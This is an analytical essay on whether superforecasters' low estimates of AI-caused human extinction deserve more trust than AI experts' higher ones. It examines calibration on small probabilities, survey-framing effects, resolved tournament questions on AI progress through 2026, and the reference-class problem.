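The IARPA contest wasn't a test of small probabilities. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the organisers looked for questions of medium difficulty, about events that experts gave between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. The organisers thought nearly everyone would get easier questions right. One example of a question that is too easy is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

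Nassim Taleb and colleagues had called superforecasting research a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and his coauthors replied that assessing extreme risks had never been the goal. They conceded that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They wrote that no one had tested whether their way of selecting and training forecasters produces teams that can handle extreme risks. But they added that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping.

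Their rough figures for forecasting skill help explain why the benefit would shrink. If superforecasters set their threshold for raising an alarm so that they catch half of the events that happen, they also raise false alarms for 16% of the events that don't. At the same hit rate, ordinary forecasters raise false alarms for 31%. If half of all the events in question happen, a superforecaster's alarm is correct 76% of the time and an ordinary forecaster's 62%. If only one event in a thousand happens, the figures are 0.3% and 0.16%. The superforecaster's alarms are then about twice as reliable, but almost all of them are false, and a tournament of normal length would probably contain too few real events for anyone to notice the difference.

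Although the questions were of medium difficulty, they provide some evidence about low forecasts because people could update until a question closed. A 40% chance that a leader will fall by June may be close to zero by the last week of May. In the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities are more accurate than vague phrases such as "very unlikely". They divided the scale into seven equal ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and measured how much accuracy fell. The lowest range went from 0% to 14%, so every forecast in it became about 7%. This made the superforecasters' Brier scores in that range 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters in general, the average score also got worse, but the median score got slightly better, probably because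 many of them were too confident in their very low forecasts.

This is the best evidence for premise 2. It suggests that superforecasters usually have good reason to give a number well below 7% when they do. But they could be quite wrong about small risks and still do well on this test. Suppose they give a 0.38% chance to events that happen 3% of the time. Their expected loss is 0.0007, and replacing their forecasts with 7% would increase it to about 0.0017. Their precision would appear to help even though their estimates were eight times too low.

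Another of the study's results has the same limitation. The researchers estimated how finely people could divide the probability scale before extra detail stopped improving their scores. The average superforecaster managed about 11 equal divisions, each about nine percentage points wide. Both 0.38% and 3% fall in the lowest division. Superforecasters may make finer distinctions near zero than elsewhere, but this measure covers the whole scale, so it can't show whether they do.

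The researchers repeated the seven-range test with the logarithmic score, and superforecasters again did better with their original numbers. But this score gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast if the event happens, so the researchers first changed every 0% to 1%. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed any difference between a forecaster who says 0% and one who says 1%.

The 888,328 forecasts provide less evidence about how well superforecasters handle small probabilities than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they cover only 380 questions and people who forecast the same event tend to be right or wrong together. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated the data as 380 observations. About 109,000 of the forecasts were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made within two weeks of the closing date. It is much easier to be confident that a government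 will survive another ten days than that humanity will survive until 2100.

The most direct evidence would be a graph of how often events happen when superforecasters give them a 0.5%, 1% or 2% chance. Nobody seems to have published one. There is indirect evidence that superforecasters' estimates below 5% are useful, but almost no evidence on whether those below 1% are accurate.

Some statistical methods would suit such a study better than an average score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a way to check forecasts of extreme events separately, which can show whether a forecaster overestimates or underestimates their probability. Tetlock and colleagues also mention an index for rare events that works better with sparse data. Both methods still need outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and those outcomes are missing in this case.

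Some superforecasters also put the risk of extinction at exactly zero, which is hard to take literally because nobody has good grounds for saying that extinction is impossible. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros on four of the tournament's extinction questions. They probably meant that the risk was too small to matter. Changing every 0% to 0.001% would leave the median the same, but the zeros show that some people with excellent records don't distinguish carefully between a very small risk and no risk.

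### How the way of asking changes the answer

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". His main reason for concern was the survey of college graduates, whose answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the 912 graduates about the same risks as the tournament's participants. Their median estimates by 2100 were 2% for AI extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to the superforecasters' and experts' answers. The institute then showed people from this group the probabilities of about ten events, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to estimate the risks again, this time as "1 in X". Their median fell to 1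 in 30 million for AI extinction, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%, and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

Some of the respondents were probably not estimating a probability. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger said they could have been very badly calibrated, or could have been trying only to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is good evidence of what they believed.

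The second survey also made two changes at once, adding the examples and replacing percentages with odds. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. One thought people associate percentages with everyday events and odds of "1 in X" with things like lotteries. Another had the opposite intuition and proposed two further surveys, one giving the rare examples as percentages and the other keeping the odds but using more common events, such as rolling a five or dying in a car accident, which has a lifetime probability of about 1 in 100.

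Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. One good guess doesn't prove much, but it shows that examples of rare events don't always push people towards very low estimates.

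As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the list of examples on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, giving a personal view in the comments on the announcement, expected both groups to be less affected than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views about these risks, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

The superforecasters' other forecasts give this some support. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were willing to use numbers far below 1%. Their medians for 2100 were also fairly similar during and after the tournament. But people can answer similar questions consistently and still give very different answers after reading about lightning deaths and future presidents.

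A reader replied to the employee that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could matter. If the examples reduced the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by a factor of a thousand, it would be about 1 in 260,000. An eightfold reduction would equal the whole gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. If different examples made the superforecasters' estimate 2.7 times as high, it would exceed 1%. Without an experiment, nobody can say how much of the gap between the two groups reflects beliefs about AI and how much reflects habits in using small numbers.

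Researchers can test those habits on questions with known answers. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how accurately people estimate small and medium probabilities when researchers ask in different ways. Suitable questions include the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up. He also suggested making the questions gradually harder, such as asking about the risk of death by lightning fifty years from now, when technology may have changed it.

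This kind of test would give premise 2 much better support than election forecasts can, because each person could answer hundreds of questions about small probabilities in a few days. In a comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, one reader suggested using the results to reanalyze the tournament. The institute could leave out participants who judge small probabilities badly, or give more weight to those who judge them well, and see how much the estimates change.

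## How the two groups have scored since 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers. The results test premise 1 because superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions in the same months. They also test the part of premise 3 about AI, because several of the questions asked how fast AI would improve.

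### Accuracy on the 38 questions

Besides AI, the questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Experts scored almost the same as superforecasters even on questions in their own field, where they should have had the greatest advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant.

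With 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two groups, but it would probably have detected a large one. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the 3rd percentile. Premise 1 is therefore well supported if the "other people" are the public, but the study provides no evidence for it if they are specialists.

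Individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either a rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen.

The forecasters' results on unlikely events are partly excusable. Suppose the right probability that some country uses a nuclear weapon before a deadline is 1%. Predicting no change amounts to a forecast of 0%, which gets a perfect score in the 99 cases out of 100 where nothing happens, so it will usually beat a forecaster who correctly says 1%. The results on slow-moving quantities are harder to excuse, because extending the past trend did at least as well as months of research and argument.

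The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend. The benefit of combining forecasts gives some support to the 0.38% figure, which is the median of 88 forecasts, but it gives the same kind of support to the experts' 3%, which is also a median, so it is no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

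### The AI questions

The two groups were much further apart on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what later happened on four questions. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. The last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

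| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters gave all four outcomes lower probabilities than the experts did. By Bayes' rule, each outcome multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by the ratio in the last column. The experts' four probabilities multiply to 0.2% and the superforecasters' to 0.003%, so if the outcomes were independent, the combined odds would be about 65 to 1.

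The multiplication is valid only if someone who learned that AI had done surprisingly well on MATH would leave their MMLU forecast unchanged. Any sensible forecaster would change it, because the four results had a common cause. Large language models improved much faster than most people in 2022 expected.

As a simple model, suppose there were two possible futures in 2022: one with fast progress in language models, where all four outcomes happen, and one with slow progress, where none do. Each group's probability for all four outcomes together is then its probability for the fast future. We can estimate that from the group's average over the four questions, which was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. On this model, the odds in the experts' favour fall from 65 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

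A less extreme model gives a similar result. If each outcome has a 70% chance in the fast future and a 3% chance in the slow one, the odds are still about 3 to 1. The four results aren't perfectly linked, so the right figure is probably somewhat higher, but it is far closer to 3 than to 65.

If the evidence favors the experts 3 to 1, an outsider who started with no view about which group understands AI progress better would now give the experts a 75% chance of being that group. Clancy favors the superforecasters just as strongly on biological risks. The 75% may be too high, because few AI specialists answered some of the tournament's optional questions, and only five of them forecast when AGI would arrive.

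An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the prediction company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers also guessed too low at first, but they were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it. This failure to adjust is more troubling than the original error, because superforecasters are supposed to be unusually good at learning from their mistakes.

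Steinhardt's contest is only partly separate evidence, because it also used MATH and the same surge in language models caused the surprises. Specialist knowledge was not necessary for a good forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated, along with Steinhardt himself.

### Knowledge of AI or faith in progress

The experts might have scored better on AI because they know the field. Specialists might also tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they work on, which would raise their scores in any field that moved fast, even if they had no special insight.

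The climate questions support the second explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Both groups expected far too much progress, and the experts' errors were larger.

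If specialists simply expect their own technology to advance quickly, that would explain why they did well on AI, badly on hydrogen, and about as well as superforecasters overall. Using the AI results to support the experts' view of extinction would then give them credit for the same habit that failed on hydrogen.

However, the AI specialists weren't uncritical enthusiasts. They gave the progress that occurred an average probability of only 24.6%, which was still too low. In the survey after the tournament, according to Hadshar's post on AI timelines, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 20%, compared with 25% for experts from all fields. If they had merely had too much faith in their own subject, their median should have been higher than that of the other experts. Researchers' calibration also improved during Steinhardt's contest, which looks more like learning than enthusiasm.

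The participants' written arguments suggest a further explanation. One team attributed its members' differences over timing to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The long view took in about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, many of which had failed. Discounting such excitement is a good habit on most subjects and probably helped superforecasters with hydrogen, but on AI it led them to give too little weight to several years of unusually fast improvement. Some of them saw this danger, as another team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

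With only two technologies to compare, we can't say how much of the experts' lead on AI came from knowledge. We would need AI questions on which progress was disappointing to separate the explanations. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on AI risk, suggests that such questions exist. Forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If AI specialists had also been closer than superforecasters on the measures that were overestimated, we would have much stronger evidence that their lead came from knowledge.

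### The record to late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, who had highly accurate records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared forecasts from the panel and elsewhere with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

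Some of the misses were large:

- On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts and superforecasters. AI reached 53% a year early.
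- The evaluation group METR measures AI by how long its tasks would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The figure was $100 billion by July.

Customers were also paying for AI sooner than superforecasters expected. The revenue forecast is important because it doesn't rely on benchmarks, which sceptics often say exaggerate how useful AI is.

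Todd's comparison is biased toward finding underestimates, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. But this bias doesn't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI passed the panel's typical forecast a year early and then more than doubled its score.

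Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but it was about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for one of hacking skills. These respondents did much better on FrontierMath than Todd and most of the panel, who expected a lower score for a date one year later. Since a good forecast was possible, the difficulty of predicting AI progress doesn't fully explain the panel's miss.

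Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. AI began to improve faster in 2024, but he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal numbers of points in equal times. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes about as long to rise from 10% to 20% as it took to rise from 2% to 4%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. Neither correction requires deep knowledge of AI, so superforecasters could make them too.

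They appear to be adjusting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. But forecasters who have used the evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. When estimates move in the same direction year after year, the earlier ones were probably too low.

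### What the Millennium Problem shows

The most striking miss is the 5% chance that Alexander reports for AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one that had been open for roughly 90 years, along with a computer-checked proof. The system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time, known as a "blow-up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

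A single event like this proves little about calibration. One in twenty of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen, and those are the ones people write about. The forecasters also lacked some information. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the model had been in training only since late August, and OpenAI set it to work on the problems on 1 September. Even Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

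The event also does little to separate superforecasters from experts. It would favour AI specialists by 4 to 1 if they had given it 20%, but in a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave 26.5% for a solution before 2030. Spread evenly from the question's opening to 2030, this is about 5% a year, the same as the superforecasters' figure. The Metaculus question was stricter, since it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

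Bad luck is a poor explanation for the Navier–Stokes miss. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, and a forecaster who had merely been unlucky about Navier–Stokes would not expect those to be solved at the same time. One large improvement in mathematical ability could explain all of the solutions, so they are not hundreds of separate forecasting failures.

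Alexander notes that the best AI forecasting systems made the same mistake as the top human forecasters, which also matters for premise 3. These systems have no careers to protect and have not lived through decades of disappointed hopes for AI, so the mistake probably does not come from a quirk of the people who become superforecasters. Good scores on elections and prices do not seem to be a reliable sign of skill at forecasting AI progress, for people or AI systems.

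The tournament's next large set of outcomes is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 9. If the answer is "no", the odds in the superforecasters' favour would be multiplied by only about 1.09, so being right would give them almost no support.

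### Speed and danger

Superforecasters can reply that none of these questions was about danger. Someone in 1950 could have badly underestimated the growth of air travel and still have been right to expect that flying would become very safe. Similarly, people who were wrong about when AI would win an Olympiad medal may be right that it won't kill everyone.

The tournament's answers about AGI give this reply some support, because both groups already thought AGI was likely this century. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a median probability of 74.8% that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 87% among the five AI specialists who answered, and 85% among experts from all fields. The superforecasters' low estimate therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from doubt that AGI would arrive this century, which the surprises since 2022 would have undermined directly.

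Suppose AI can cause extinction only if AGI exists, and that AGI is certain to arrive by 2100. We can then divide each group's extinction estimate by the probability it gave to AGI arriving by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate rises from 0.38% to 0.51% (0.38% divided by 0.748), and the experts' rises from 3% to 3.4% (3% divided by 0.87). The experts' estimate is still almost seven times the superforecasters', down from about eight times. Someone can therefore concede that the superforecasters were wrong to doubt AGI and still estimate the risk of extinction at about half a percent.

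This calculation assumes that AGI will arrive but keeps the superforecasters' spread of dates. They gave AGI only a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, so most of their probability was on the second half of the century. An earlier arrival would leave more years before 2100 in which AI could cause extinction, so the adjustment to 0.51% is probably too small.

The survey after the tournament comes closer to testing this, since it produced the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The survey also defined AGI more strictly, and they gave only a 13% chance that it would arrive by then. Their answers are therefore more consistent than their date for "advanced AI" suggested. The same superforecasters had put the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.225% in the tournament. A 13% chance of a 1% risk accounts for 0.13 percentage points of that, which leaves about 0.1 for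 every other way AI might cause extinction.

Even 1% may overstate the effect of AGI. The survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause, so some respondents may have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the tournament, the superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from all causes. Assuming AGI probably raises their estimate for extinction from AI to between 0.5% and 1%. The AI experts' median on the same assumption was 6%, so most of the disagreement remains.

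More of the gap closes if both groups assume that AI transforms the economy. The survey asked about a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, and the AI experts gave it 15%. Assuming it happens, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. The experts' figure is then three times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times in the tournament, where the survey's respondents had forecast AI extinction without this assumption. The dispute seems to depend more on how large AI's effects will be than on when AGI will arrive.

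However, these answers are unreliable. The same survey asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, and the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 5% for AI experts. Both are lower than the answers for 2070, which is inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The 2070 question used the phrase "transformative AI", which may have made people think of more dramatic possibilities. The 25% chance of explosive growth that AI specialists gave during the tournament also looks much less reliable, because it came from five people, and the median among the 23 who took the survey was 5%.

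### Why the misses still count

The superforecasters' estimate of danger depends partly on how fast AI improves. They expected regulation and slow adoption to make AI's effects gradual, which would give people time to notice problems and fix them. If AI improves much faster than they expected, people will have less time to do this.

The other way is less direct. People who are repeatedly surprised by what AI can do probably don't understand well how it develops. That understanding matters even more for judging whether a much more capable system would be dangerous than for predicting next year's test scores, because it involves guessing what the system could do, whether anyone could control it, and how governments and companies would respond. People who mispredicted the scores, which is the easier task, could still be right about the danger, but outsiders have less reason to assume they are.

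This doubt also applies to AI specialists, who underestimated progress too, though by less. Almost nobody foresaw the results in mathematics. The doubt doesn't automatically favour a higher estimate, since people who understand AI poorly might overlook safeguards as easily as dangers. The superforecasters' expectation of gradual effects has also held up in some areas. Todd notes that most forecasters expected little effect on employment or total economic output by now, and they have been right. If the economy is absorbing powerful AI slowly, that is some evidence for the superforecasters' view of the world, though the effects may only be delayed.

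The resolved questions therefore do little to test the superforecasters' arguments about danger, but they remove a reason to accept those arguments on trust. The more accurate forecasters in the tournament did not consistently hold any particular view of long-term risk, and the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on AI progress, the only part of the subject with outcomes to score. The risk may be below one percent because an AI would struggle to hunt down people in the Sahara, but the scores so far give no extra reason to believe that.

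## Whether short-range skill reaches to 2100 and to events without precedent

The tournament questions with known outcomes covered at most three years, and many concerned things that people had measured for years, such as test scores and energy prices. The question about AI extinction covers 78 years and an event that has never happened. Premise 3 is that forecasting skill carries over to both the longer period and the unprecedented event.

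A distant date and a lack of precedent are separate problems for forecasters. A distant date does not always make an event hard to predict. Poast points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that we can predict fairly well what someone will do tomorrow, and also that the continents will eventually rejoin. An event without precedent can be hard to forecast even a week ahead.

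### Forecasts over years and decades

Luke Muehlhauser could learn little from the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. According to his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, a description that may or may not cover a chess computer. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule, such as extending the trend, to compare their forecasts with. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from.

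Tetlock's tournaments avoided most of these faults, but most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Encouragingly, superforecasters did roughly as well about 375 days before a question closed as they did at 125 days, although ordinary forecasters at 375 days were on the correct side of 50% no more often than chance. According to Open Philanthropy's review, this is compatible with accuracy that declines "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but the data stop at about a year, so they can't show whether it does. Tetlock wrote that in his earlier research on political experts, accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but when Muehlhauser checked the scores, he found a smaller drop than he had assumed from that description.

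The two studies that Clancy cites cover somewhat longer-range forecasts. In one, superforecasters and academics predicted the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years later. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect. This counts in their favour, because judging uncertainty well would matter a great deal in a forecast for 2100. However, researchers have measured the effects of many earlier development programmes, so the forecasters had plenty of evidence to draw on.

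In the other study, futurists and biosecurity specialists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the estimates and found that they implied 1.23 attacks at the lower ends of the experts' ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the upper ends. There was apparently one attack, which suggests to Clancy that the experts were too pessimistic.

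That is weak evidence. If attacks are independent of one another, exactly one attack is only about twice as likely when the expected number is 1.23 as when it is 2.75. Even if the midpoints were right, about a quarter of decades would have one attack or none. The study also included no superforecasters, so it can't show that they would have done better. At most, it gives a reason to lower specialists' estimates for dangers that come from people, over a period about an eighth as long as the one to 2100.

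The longest test comes from Tetlock's own research. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give foresight a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

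On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 (lower is better), against 0.057 for everyone else. Over 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat a rule of predicting no change. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat that rule over much shorter periods. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is not a significant difference, and errors grew with time two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

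So some foresight can last for 25 years, which is the best evidence for the part of premise 3 about time. But the people who showed it were specialists, not generalists. A defender of the superforecasters can reply that the generalists in this study were well educated but not selected for accuracy. The specialists' lead also depends on how they judged just three countries that went nuclear: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

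The researchers attribute the specialists' lead to knowing what to ask, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, and whether an alliance could reassure it or sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. The engineering behind a bomb is also much better understood than the politics behind a secession. AI specialists may have a similar list of questions, but they can't yet check it against any case in which people lost control of a very powerful AI.

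The study cannot show how accurate one-percent forecasts are, because participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Tetlock told them to answer zero if they thought the true figure was closer to zero than to 10%, so someone who believed 0.38% and someone who believed 3% would both have written zero. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

### The century-long forecasts of nuclear war

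In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better over 10 and 25 years. The two groups gave nearly the same answer for the longer periods, so, as Tetlock and colleagues observe, knowing who has the better record doesn't help estimate the risk for 2047 or 2097.

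The two groups' estimates of AI extinction in the tournament also get closer, in ratio, as the period gets longer. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. By this measure, the groups are furthest apart on the dates for which a short-range record is most relevant. But the argument is about 2100, and the superforecasters' median rises from 0.03% for 2050 to 0.38% for 2100. More than nine-tenths of the risk they estimated for this century falls after 2050, beyond the 25 years that Tetlock's study covers.

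The specialists' good scores on nuclear war may also be partly due to luck. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years. If one had happened before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, which would have reversed the ranking even though everyone's reasoning was the same. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will lose their standing after a sudden catastrophe if they were more dismissive of it than other people. Superforecasters are more dismissive of AI extinction than other people, and their reputation will hold as long as no catastrophe happens, whether the risk is tiny or substantial.

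### The forecaster who announces an alien landing

Even if accuracy didn't decline with time, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* would still apply. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They say this would not change their beliefs about aliens, because an alien landing is too unlike an election for the skill to carry over. They think the same of AI extinction, which is unlike anything forecasters have been right or wrong about.

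The example is persuasive partly because almost everyone starts out thinking an alien landing next year is extremely unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion, and treats the announcement as strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by a thousand, would end up at one in a million and still not expect aliens. So our refusal to believe the forecaster doesn't prove that the track record counts for nothing. On AI extinction, people start from much less extreme and much more varied estimates, so even weak evidence from a track record could make a practical difference.

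The objection has a firmer basis in how forecasters arrive at their numbers. They usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at similar drivers in the same city. No single class is ever the correct one, but for car accidents the choice doesn't matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might change the estimate by 20%. AI extinction has no past cases, so a forecaster has to decide which other events to treat as similar.

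Before anyone can put a probability on a one-off event, they have to decide what kind of event it is, and different descriptions lead to different probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay, applies his argument to AI. Scepticism about giving probabilities to unique events goes back at least to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note. The usual modern answer is that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, but Hájek's argument applies to that interpretation too.

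The argument from track records works only if forecasters' beliefs match the world. It isn't enough for 0.38% to be a degree of belief that is consistent with a forecaster's other beliefs, because someone who believes 40% may be equally consistent. An outsider would then have no reason to adopt either figure.

Superforecasters do well on ordinary questions, even though those also require choosing a reference class. The Cosmos Institute essay explains this by treating calibration as a property of a forecaster's overall policy, not of any single forecast. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly concludes that making many statistical predictions at once helps reduce the problem, but that statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. A badly chosen class on one question out of 400 hardly affects a superforecaster's average, but here only the extinction question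 matters.

### Three starting points

The essay describes AI extinction in three ways: as a new technology going wrong, as a catastrophe for a whole species, and as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. It gives no probabilities for them. The figures below are illustrations based on rough counts, not anyone's forecast.

Two of them use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to avoid giving an event zero chance just because it hasn't happened yet. If an event has happened in k of n past cases, the rule gives it a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next case.

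| Description of AI extinction | Past cases | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology goes wrong | None of 50 transformative technologies wiped out humanity | 1.9% |
| A species dies out | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years | 0.008% over 78 years |
| A more capable intelligence arrives | All of five other human species died out after ours appeared | 86% |

The highest figure is about 11,000 times the lowest, and each would change if someone counted differently. The first figure falls to 0.2% if someone counts 500 technologies instead of 50, and it is below 1% only if the count exceeds 98. Counting past technologies is also a problem in itself, because if one of them had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it.

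The 86% depends just as much on which species we count. Adding the seven surviving species of non-human great apes, which have also had to live alongside a more capable species, lowers it to 43%. A forecaster would have to reduce either number a great deal to get an estimate for 2100, because both apply only if AI becomes far more capable than people, and because the other human species took many thousands of years to disappear.

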